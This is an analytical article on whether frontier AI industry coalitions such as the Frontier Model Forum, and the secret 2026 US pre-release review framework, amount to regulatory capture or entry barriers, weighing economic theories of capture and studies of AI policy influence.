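# Regulatory capture and entry-barrier critiques of frontier AI industry coalitions

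## Frontier AI coalitions, their members and their critics

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, and since 2023 some of those companies have worked together on safety in bodies that most other developers cannot join. The main coalition is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-funded non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that three of the six also plan a private standards body.

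Members say they cooperate to pool technical knowledge for everyone's benefit. Critics suspect that the largest firms will use this cooperation to steer regulation towards their own interests (regulatory capture) and to burden smaller competitors with costs that barely affect large firms (an entry barrier). Other critics say the coalitions focus lawmakers' attention on catastrophic risks, such as AI-aided biological attacks, and away from the harm AI already does through discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. These complaints often appear together but rest on different premises, so evidence for one may not support another.

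### Frontier, closed and open-weight models

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) defines "frontier" relative to existing models. Its *Our mission* page counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer can therefore trail the leader by up to about a year and still qualify. The FMF says it chose this looser definition to include more participants.

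Legislators chose computation because it is easier to measure. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the thresholds as 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the elementary arithmetic steps of training) in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California and New York. As chips get cheaper, more developers cross a fixed threshold each year unless somebody raises it, whereas the FMF's definition always applies to the leading developers and those close behind them.

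Training such a model takes vast numbers of specialised chips and a small, expensive pool of researchers. Reflection AI, a startup founded in early 2024 by two researchers from Google's DeepMind, illustrates the cost of entry. It now presents itself as America's open frontier lab. The forecasting firm FutureSearch estimates that it has raised about $4.6 billion and employs around 230 people, but still classes it as a challenger. No regulator set these costs, and they would remain if the FMF dissolved, so critics have to argue that coalitions add to them.

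A company can release a trained model as closed or open-weight. It keeps a closed model's weights (the numbers that training produced, also called parameters) on its own servers, and customers send requests over the internet. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run them on their own machines and modify them. Open-weight release is less than full open source, since the developer may keep the training data and code private.

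For safety, the most important difference between open and closed models is control after release. The developer of a closed model can repair a safeguard or cut off a customer, but nobody can recall weights from the internet. This is why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has doubts about open frontier models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The chip maker Nvidia and many other companies that support open weights acknowledge in a July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders against AI-aided attacks need models of comparable strength, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

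The companies' sources of revenue differ along much the same line. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, while Nvidia sells chips, which people need for every extra model they run. Axios finds that a firm's source of revenue helps predict its view of open weights. That is a reason to be equally wary of safety arguments from companies that sell access and competition arguments from a company that sells hardware.

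### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Five days earlier, the same four companies, along with Amazon, Meta and the startup Inflection, had made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House, including a promise to share safety findings with one another. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien thought the forum lent weight to those commitments. In the joint announcement, which Google's *Frontier Model Forum* post reproduces, the founders promised benefits for "the entire AI ecosystem", including technical evaluations and a public library of solutions. The forum admitted Amazon and Meta in May 2024, but Inflection never joined.

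The FMF gives itself three tasks: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of frontier safety, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. It concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. Its workstreams cover biology, cyber risks, the security of AI systems themselves, and companies' frameworks for managing severe risks, but not discrimination or labour conditions. Most of the workstreams' output is public, and by September 2026 the FMF's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports.

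One of those briefs, from February 2026, concerns adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a competitor's model without permission. Here the members' security concerns coincide with their commercial interests. The July letter's signatories warn lawmakers against sweeping restrictions on distillation, which they consider an ordinary and useful technique.

Executive director Chris Meserole runs the FMF under an operating board drawn from the member firms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) names six board members, one per firm, four of whom work in policy or public affairs. The founders also planned an advisory board with outside members. Their 2023 announcement, which remains on the FMF's site as Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, said they would set up the board within months and that its members would have a diversity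 of backgrounds. A 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page still promised a board that would include academia and civil society, but by September 2026 the page no longer included this promise. The FMF's description of its governance does not mention an advisory board, and it is unclear whether one ever met.

Member fees pay for all this, and the sums are small. The FMF's operating revenue was $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025.

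The separate AI Safety Fund holds about $12 million from the four founding firms and from philanthropic donors such as Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round of grants and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses 322 questions to measure how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Regulators, academics and the companies can all use the test. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, managed the fund at first. After the institute announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, took over and now administers the fund's grants for research into the dangers of their products.

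Information-sharing is probably the most tangible benefit exclusive to members. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page describes an agreement that the six firms signed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities in models, such as jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards); threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The FMF's mandate also includes sharing with civil society and government, and the FMF says it wants to refine the arrangement to support collaboration with the wider field. For now, only members are parties to the agreement, so a startup whose model shares a weakness with a member's may learn of it late or not at all.

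The FMF says it does not lobby, although it is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce, which are allowed to. Between September 2024 and March 2026 it filed five public comments with US agencies and the White House, and in June 2026 it testified before a House subcommittee on AI security. These activities can be consistent with its claim, because US lobbying law does not count testimony to a committee, or answers to a published request for comment, as lobbying contacts.

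Mark Fagan, who lectures on lobbying at Harvard, defines lobbying more broadly. When the FMF launched, he told Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. He also thought lawmakers would have little choice but to draw on the companies' expertise, since regulators will always know less about a model than the people who built it, and he held policymakers responsible for preventing undue influence. The FMF does lobby by Fagan's standard, though modestly and in public. Its members also employ their own lobbyists, so the FMF's abstention is a poor guide to how much influence they exert.

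### How a firm gets in

The Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) *Membership* page sets out conditions for joining and gives an e-mail address for inquiries, so the FMF is not strictly invitation-only. A candidate must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose public-safety and societal risks, publish guidelines for dealing with those risks, have review processes that can delay or suspend a release, and support outside safety research. It must also commit to taking part in the FMF's work and helping fund it for at least three years.

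The capability condition excludes nearly everyone, though it may be flexible. When Amazon and Meta joined, the Frontier Model Forum said they had to show that they were "actively building toward or deploying" frontier models, and a well-funded startup could make the same claim. Such a firm could also afford to join. Divided evenly among six members, the Forum's 2025 revenue comes to half a million dollars each, which is far less than the cost of training a frontier model.

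The required acknowledgement of risk is more interesting because a developer that considers frontier dangers overblown cannot join without conceding the point. Developers that release open weights can join, as Meta did after publishing the weights of some of its most advanced models.

The Frontier Model Forum does not identify who judges candidates for membership, and it describes no appeal for firms it refuses. It also does not list applicants, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given rival stayed away by choice. "Invitation-only" is false as a description of the published rule, but it comes close to describing the Forum's discretion, because conditions as open to interpretation as a "proven commitment" to safety leave a good deal to whoever decides.

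In practice, the FMF has announced no new member since May 2024. Its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, quotes executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none from a new member. It quotes nobody from Meta either, but the FMF has not announced that Meta has left. Younger challengers such as Reflection AI are still not members, and neither is SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business.

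Anyone, including non-members, may comment on the rating scheme until 21 December 2026, and the Frontier Model Forum will review the comments "in consultation with our members". The scheme scores a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easily an attacker could find and use the technique. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared it to CVSS, the common scale for rating software vulnerabilities. If the industry adopts the scheme as widely as CVSS, it will affect companies that had no hand in writing it.

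### Who objects, and to what

Open-source advocates, such as Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, object to safety policy that assumes closed models are safer and treats releasing weights openly as inherently hazardous. Smaller developers and their investors object that a few dominant firms settle the rules with government in private and that these rules will entrench those firms. AI ethics researchers object that the coalitions' preoccupation with catastrophe draws attention and money away from people AI is already harming.

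There is some evidence for each objection. In August 2026 the White House and a handful of leading companies agreed on a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models before release. The White House kept the text secret, and Semafor reported that smaller and open-source companies had generally been left out of the talks. On the ethics researchers' complaint, Ee and O'Brien noted in 2023 that the White House commitments emphasized safety and security, while the US government's main guidance on AI risk had listed them alongside privacy and fairness.

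Membership of the FMF is a poor guide to what a company thinks about open weights. Meta and Microsoft, both FMF members, signed the July letter for open weights alongside startups and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI added their names within days, but Anthropic did not. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Mistral and Reflection AI among the partners in a coalition for open security tools. Before joining the FMF, Meta had launched a rival AI Alliance with IBM. ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* noted that the alliance included none of the FMF's founders.

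The critics disagree even more sharply about what should happen next. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) collects reactions to the secret review scheme. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime" and feared it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than the previous administration's approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules for advanced AI, complained that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only the companies have read it. Both object to the secrecy, but Thierer wants fewer rules and the non-profit wants stronger ones.

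When the FMF launched, Futurism's *Extracurricular Clubhouse* dismissed it as mostly symbolic because no government could enforce its rules with fines or prosecutions. If that is right, the FMF's best practices do not burden small developers, who can ignore them. They become an entry barrier only if a legislature, a regulator or a large customer makes them compulsory. The FMF does hope to shape official standards, and four of its five public comments went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that writes technical guidance on AI risk, or to the AI safety body inside that agency.

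## What regulatory capture means and how it could be shown

The complaint that large AI developers will use safety rules against their competitors applies an older theory of regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler challenged the view that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. He argued that industries generally acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit.

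Stigler began with the power to coerce, which the state has and private firms lack. An industry can ask the state for cash, help in fixing prices, measures against substitute products (as butter producers wanted against margarine), or controls on the entry of new rivals. Stigler thought an industry would usually prefer entry controls to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that claim a share of it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines and had not let in any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938.

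Informed voters would reject many of these favours, but each consumer loses too little to bother finding out about them, while each firm gains enough to make organising worthwhile. Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that the more compact group wins such a contest (ProMarket, 2021), and the developers of frontier AI are a very compact group. But in Stigler's theory, small firms also have political weight beyond their market share. When the US government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input and the largest received 3.8%. Stigler considered this pattern typical of industries with many firms, so even on his theory incumbents will not always beat startups.

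Stigler also tested the theory on truck weight limits, which every US state had in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Across 48 states, he found tighter limits where the average rail haul was short, which is where trucks threatened the railroads most. Limits were looser where farms had many trucks and where roads were good. Together these factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits on four-wheeled trucks. The pattern is consistent with railroad influence, but it does not show what the railroads did in most of those states, and the link with road quality is equally consistent with an honest concern for the highways.

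Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. He did leave his successors the method of inferring a law's purpose from its effects.

### A standard of proof

Inferring capture from who benefits makes it too easy to find. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Ernesto Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed the theoretical and empirical literature and judged that evidence on the causes and consequences of capture was scarce. Moss and Carpenter still broadly agreed with him in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to their 2014 volume.

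By their definition, an industry has captured a regulation only if its intent and action have consistently or repeatedly directed that regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest. Neither a motive nor a benefit to the industry is enough to show capture. The benefit may result from a mistake, a coincidence or a rule that also serves the public.

An 1892 letter shows how people come to treat weaker evidence as proof of capture. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the older such a commission got, the more it would take the railroads' view. Scholars have cited the letter as evidence ever since, but as Carpenter and Moss point out, it shows only what one interested lawyer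 expected. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to a fully proved case, but even there, no conclusive evidence shows that the airlines' own efforts caused the policy.

Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter call it weak if a regulation's benefits, minus its ordinary costs and the loss that capture adds, still reach the minimum net benefit that makes regulating worthwhile. Capture is strong if it pushes the net benefit below that minimum. Suppose the minimum is zero and a testing rule prevents $10 billion of harm at a cost of $4 billion. If companies insert clauses that waste another $3 billion, capture is weak, and the public is still $3 billion better off than with no rule. If the clauses waste $7 billion, capture is strong. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. If they are right, evidence that an industry has distorted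 a rule usually supports repairing the rule, and only occasionally repealing it.

Capture is narrower than lobbying, since companies often lobby unsuccessfully and sometimes lobby for improvements. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues call it capture only when industry influence leads to a bad rule.

Supplying expertise is harder to classify. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, a contributor to the 2014 volume, modelled regulators who need specialised information that only firms have. These regulators' decisions can favour industry even when they are trying to serve the public, and the result may still be better than a ban or no regulation. If a government agency adopts a testing method from a Frontier Model Forum brief, that alone does not show whether the agency deferred to the companies or chose the best method available.

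Industry and the public sometimes want the same policy. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found that every major interest group, including listeners, supported the US Federal Radio Commission's refusal to widen the broadcast band in 1927, partly because the refusal kept costs down. Commentators had long blamed the decision on established radio stations, since a narrow band kept competitors out, but Moss and Decker found no evidence of improper pressure in the record.

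### How companies can bend a rule

Stigler worried about industries that acquire regulation, but an industry can also capture a regulator to weaken or remove rules. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and believe it has become the more common kind. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. This is called preemption, when national law displaces state law. Companies also find it easier to campaign together for fewer rules, which can save all of them money, than for an entry barrier, which helps some and hurts others. A critic who accuses AI companies of capture therefore has to say whether they are seeking stricter or weaker rules. Evidence that a company weakened a safety rule does not support the claim that it wanted strict rules to keep startups out.

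Private information gives companies one kind of leverage. Dal Bó's review uses a three-tier model of a legislature, an agency and a firm. The firm knows things about its operations that the legislature cannot observe but the agency can sometimes discover. If the truth would bring stricter treatment, the firm has reason to reward the agency's silence, perhaps by offering officials the prospect of well-paid jobs later. An AI company that knows more about its model than officials do can get a similar result without rewarding anyone, by choosing which test results to disclose.

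Shared culture can influence officials more subtly. Those who admire an industry's people and adopt its vocabulary may come to believe that advancing the industry's agenda is the best way to serve the public. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. Wendy Li's *Regulatory capture's third face of power* (2023) develops a related account from an ethnographic study of digital trade provisions in international agreements. Because cultural capture requires no corruption, the charge is easy to make and hard to refute. Carpenter and Moss accept it only where firms deliberately shaped the intellectual climate for private benefit and the public was harmed as a result. An official who fears AI-aided biological attacks might have acquired that fear from a company briefing or from independent biologists, and it might be justified in either case.

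A company might support a rule that costs it money if the rule raises its competitors' costs by more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy, known as raising rivals' costs, in 1983. The competitors must charge more or sell less, so the company gains customers or can raise its own prices. It comes out ahead if this extra income exceeds its own cost of complying, even if no competitor goes out of business. A company's willingness to bear the cost of a safety rule is therefore weak evidence of its sincerity.

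A rule's unequal costs are weak evidence that firms sought it to hurt their rivals, because many well-meant rules also produce unequal costs. In 1987 Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that US workplace-safety and environmental rules weighed more heavily on small firms and on industries in Southern states, and they called this predation through regulation. Carpenter and Moss object that Bartel and Thomas inferred a great deal from statistical association.

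Sincere and self-interested supporters often want the same law. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, formerly of the US Federal Trade Commission, named this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after the bans on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because the bans closed legal sellers one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to act, which the bootleggers could not. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the metaphor to AI, with people who fear catastrophe as the Baptists and chief executives who want protection from startups as the bootleggers.

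The bootleggers-and-Baptists metaphor is a good guide to where to look for capture, but it settles little. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, and Wei and colleagues note that some companies' accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests. A company's leaders may also fear AI's risks and stand to profit from regulation at the same time. And whether a harm is serious enough to justify regulation does not depend on who profits from the rules.

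### A three-part test

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone alleging capture to state a model of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, to show that policy moved away from it, and to show industry action and intent that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. For a particular rule, this comes down to a three-part test:

1. Departure: the rule departs from the public interest, on an account of that interest that the critic has stated.
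2. Effort: the industry knowingly worked for that departure.
3. Difference: the industry's work made the difference.

Regulatory capture is hardest to judge when a rule does some good. For example, a law might require every developer to test its models for help with biological weapons before release. The tests would catch dangerous models, but they would also cost each developer about the same amount, which an incumbent would hardly notice and which would delay a startup by months. Real laws have had similarly mixed effects. Conversable Economist (2022), summarising the economist Sam Peltzman's reassessment of Stigler, mentions US drug approval, whose costs large companies handle far better than small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer and led many smaller ones to exit.

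A testing requirement can burden startups without departing from the public interest. If no cheaper test would catch the same dangers, the law may serve the public even though incumbents are delighted with it. The law should be compared with the best practicable alternative. Suppose the government could offer startups a free testing service that is just as accurate and costs the public little. A law without that service would depart from the public interest by omitting it, though the testing requirement itself would still be sound.

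Evidence of effort has to show that incumbents tried to keep the service out. Speeches praising safety testing would not show this, since incumbents could have wanted both the tests and the service. A letter asking legislators to delete the service because it would help competitors would be strong evidence.

To show that the letter made the difference, a critic would need to know what legislators would have done without it. If they had already dropped the service to save money, the letter didn't change the outcome. If the service was in the draft, was removed after meetings with the companies and had no other opponents, it is fairly safe to infer that the letter made the difference. Even then, this would be a weak form of capture as long as the testing was worth its full cost, and the remedy would be to restore the service.

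Critics often allege capture without evidence that firms worked to bring it about. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to US limits on cotton dust once they had met them. He concluded that the firms now valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing US policy would also explain why the firms stopped asking.

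Carpenter and Moss admit that a test requiring proof of intent will miss some real capture, because companies seldom write down that they are acting against the public. Failure to prove capture therefore doesn't show that none occurred. Secrecy makes capture even harder to prove. While the White House withholds the text of its August 2026 agreement on pre-release review, outsiders cannot even establish whether the scheme departs from the public interest.

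### Whether AI rules are especially prone to capture

In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued that there are specific reasons to expect capture of AI safety rules, and that their drafters should plan for it. Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) draws on Metcalf to criticize technology-specific laws more broadly. Dickinson argues that such laws concentrate their benefits on a few incumbents and spread their costs thinly over everyone else, and that agencies lacking expertise turn to the regulated companies for guidance. He adds that the technology changes so quickly that lawmakers have to guess where it is going, and may fix their guesses in law. He would mostly leave AI to existing general law, such as fraud, injury and contract law, and let courts adapt it case by case.

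These are good reasons to expect companies to have influence, but not to expect that influence to run in a particular direction. A compact, rich and well-informed industry can use the same advantages to block or weaken a safety rule as to turn it against startups. Any suspicion those advantages cast on a strict law therefore applies to the absence of a law too. How susceptible institutions are to capture also depends on their design. Moss and Carpenter list defences that agencies already use or could adopt, including public comment periods, court review, independent experts and officials whose job is to argue the other side. Metcalf's argument supports building such defences into AI rules, but it does not establish Dickinson's preference for having few such rules, which would need evidence that capture of AI regulation is likely to be strong.

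### What experts and news reports can prove

Two studies have directly looked for capture in AI policy. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024, mostly with people in the United States who worked in government, research or civil society. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industries influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

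| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, computing power and jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical and social prestige | 7 |
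| Media capture | Influencing coverage through sponsorship and relationships | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations and similar favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying or disrupting official work | 1 |
| Information overload | Swamping officials with material | 1 |

Agenda-setting came first partly because companies had already published their own safety practices. One think-tank executive thought that announcements such as Anthropic's policy on scaling up its models, or the voluntary commitments to the White House, in effect set the agenda for regulation. A body like the Frontier Model Forum would most naturally influence regulation this way, since it publishes practices that officials can adopt as a starting point.

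The experts' fears about outcomes fit the usual critique of frontier coalitions less well. Most worried that industry would obtain weak regulation or none. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those were doubtful. One said that developers' products were not yet commercially successful enough for them to bother with regulatory moats, a reason that no longer holds. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. By contrast, a former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want their existing practices written into law, which would spare them new spending and force competitors to meet the same standard. Most interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured US policy, and Wei and colleagues caution against saying that it had.

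Interviews of this kind are good at uncovering channels of influence that leave no public trace, such as a private dinner or an official's awe of a famous executive, but poor at measuring effects. The 15 mentions of agenda-setting show only that experts in 15 interviews considered it important, and the table they had just seen may have prompted some of them. The sample was also small and not random. The experts lacked a shared standard for judging departures from the public interest. They named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and apart from preventing harm, which came up in 15 interviews, no goal came up in more than seven.

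In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a taxonomy of 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. One mechanism, standard-setting by consortia without other stakeholders, closely matches the complaint about frontier coalitions. Two team members then read each of 100 news articles and marked the mechanisms they found. Researchers on the project had collected 25 of these themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

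The team counted 249 instances and found at least one in all but 11 articles. Labelling them took a good deal of judgement. Before discussion, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and none in common in 35. They resolved their differences by discussing the evidence. The choice of articles also affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-collected articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, a gap that reflects what researchers notice and what journalists report at least as much as what companies do.

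An instance of a mechanism is also not enough to show capture under the three-part test. The taxonomy includes lobbying, sponsoring events, hyping technology and complaining of unfair treatment, all of which companies can do without changing any rule. It also includes disregarding existing laws, but breaking copyright law, for example, is different from influencing regulation. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the extent of capture or establish what caused any regulatory outcome. Their advice to treat capture as an emergency, and their summary's reference to a significant threat to the rule of law, are therefore stronger than their counts can support.

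The list of justifications they found in 49 of the articles may be their most useful result for the dispute over frontier coalitions. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it amounts to red tape (15). All 11 recurring justifications favour fewer, later, looser or voluntary rules, and none supports strict safety rules that might burden startups. This matches what most of Wei's experts feared, and it suggests that researchers looking for capture in AI have so far seen more signs of corrosive capture than of entry barriers.

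News reports can establish that a meeting took place, that an official changed jobs, or that a company made a certain argument in public. To show that a company's efforts changed a rule, a critic would need to compare successive drafts of the rule with records of who saw each draft and what they asked for.

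## Who is admitted when the rules are drafted

Critics of frontier coalitions often object to who was included in the drafting before they object to any particular rule. They argue that a small group of companies sees or writes a draft before anyone else, so the draft fits what those companies already do, and that other developers cannot correct it before it takes effect. In their view, the finished rule therefore favours the group, whether or not anyone in it meant to shut rivals out.

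Each step of the argument can fail. Officials may show companies a draft and then ignore their comments. A rule may match the largest companies' habits because those habits are sensible. Outsiders may win changes if officials publish a draft early enough. The companies consulted may also be agreeing to burdens that their competitors escape. The US framework for pre-release review is a good test of the argument, because three companies reportedly edited a draft together while most of the industry had not seen it.

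### How the US framework took shape

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary process for the government to examine the most capable models before release. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), filed for a non-profit that is suing for the details, describes how the process is meant to work. Officials decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a covered model, and chosen "trusted partners" can use it before everyone else. According to the law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency designates the covered models after consulting other officials.

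Officials first considered a mandatory 90-day review but cut it to a voluntary 30-day one, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*. Forlini (2026) noted in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the order expressly rules out any licensing or preclearance requirement.

Companies had reason to doubt how voluntary it would be. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led it to suspend two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit its next models to vetted partners. A White House official later insisted that OpenAI had not needed permission to release them (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026,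 *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

By late July the White House had sent a draft of the framework to the leading developers for comment but had published nothing. Citing Politico, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had sent joint feedback. The companies wanted to keep running A/B tests during development without government interference, and the White House reportedly agreed. In an A/B test, a developer gives different users different versions of a product and compares the results.

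Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline and went through it with invited companies at the White House on 4 August. According to Forlini's sources, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" attended. This need not contradict Semafor's report that officials generally left smaller companies out (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). A few small companies may have heard about the finished text in August, but the reports of who commented on the July draft name only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The July stage matters more to the exclusion argument because a company that first hears of a rule at a briefing has missed its best chance to change it.

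### What the early readers gained

There is less evidence that the companies benefited from early access. Reporters have traced only one change to the three companies, the one they requested on A/B tests. It meets part of the three-part test for capture, since the companies sought the change and the White House accepted it. But no one has shown that it harmed the public. Comparing versions with users is a routine way to improve a product, and reviewing every comparison would take officials a great deal of time. But these tests can expose users to an unreviewed model, and outsiders cannot check what limits the framework sets. The change does little to hurt rivals, since any developer with a covered model would presumably benefit.

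The framework's reported scope counts against the simplest version of the argument, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were trying to burden their competitors. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. During the review, a developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access. These burdens fall on the companies that commented on the draft, while open-weight developers and probably many companies with less advanced systems are exempt.

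Defenders of small meetings can also point out that only a few companies build the models the rules would cover. A startup with a modest model has nothing to submit for review, and officials who want to know whether a 30-day review is workable have to ask the companies that would go through it. This is a good reason to consult those companies first, but a weaker reason to consult only them. Customers, independent testers and firms approaching the frontier also have a stake in the rules, and they could have commented without delaying anyone's release.

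The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", according to sources cited in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The article also reports that the technical threshold is classified and that officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A firm approaching the frontier therefore has to ask the government whether the framework applies to its next model, while companies that the government already consults have a much better idea of whether it applies to theirs.

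Open-weight developers could also lose customers by being left out. Nolan found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model, and some feared that buyers would start to prefer closed models with the government's apparent approval. Others thought the exemption would help companies trying to catch up by leaving them with fewer obstacles. Which effect is larger depends on whether banks, hospitals and government departments start to treat a completed review as a seal of quality. If they do, a voluntary scheme could become an entry barrier without any change to its text, though this is only a forecast so far.

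Companies can influence a rule without seeing its drafts. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries in the week before the August meeting. Nvidia is a leading US developer of open-weight models, which the framework exempts. The meetings do not prove that Huang won the exemption, but a list of who read the draft would not include this kind of access. The exemption may not last, since officials told companies at the briefing that they were considering extending the framework to open models.

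### A finished rule that outsiders cannot read

Keeping a finished rule secret does a different kind of harm from closed drafting, because a company cannot prepare for a rule it has not read, even if the rule is fair. Semafor reported industry concern that firms without a briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. That would be bad for safety as well as competition.

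On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology sent Trump a letter signed by 28 organisations. The signatories ranged from the R Street Institute and the conservative Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. They argued that the secrecy disadvantaged smaller and open-source labs, and that a framework shared only with the largest companies "may unduly influence market structure, enable regulatory capture, and entrench" those companies' models. They also wanted Congress to see the framework before writing its own rules.

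The signatories were suitably cautious about capture. They warned that the secrecy could lead to it, but offered no evidence that it already had. Objecting to secrecy also does not commit them to reviewing more companies, since the rules can be public even if they apply to only a few. In a letter to the White House in May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had itself recommended aiming reviews at particular developers rather than particular models, arguing that a system's abilities also depend on its computing power and the software around the model.

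The best argument for secrecy is that people could exploit published test criteria. An attacker who knows exactly which hacking skills the government tests for can look for dangerous skills that it misses, and a developer could train a model to do well on the test without making it safer. According to Mitchell, defenders of the secrecy cited national security and a framework that was still changing. The coalition's signatories had accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions, and asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The Next Web, which considered the security argument strong, wrongly thought the coalition had ignored it.

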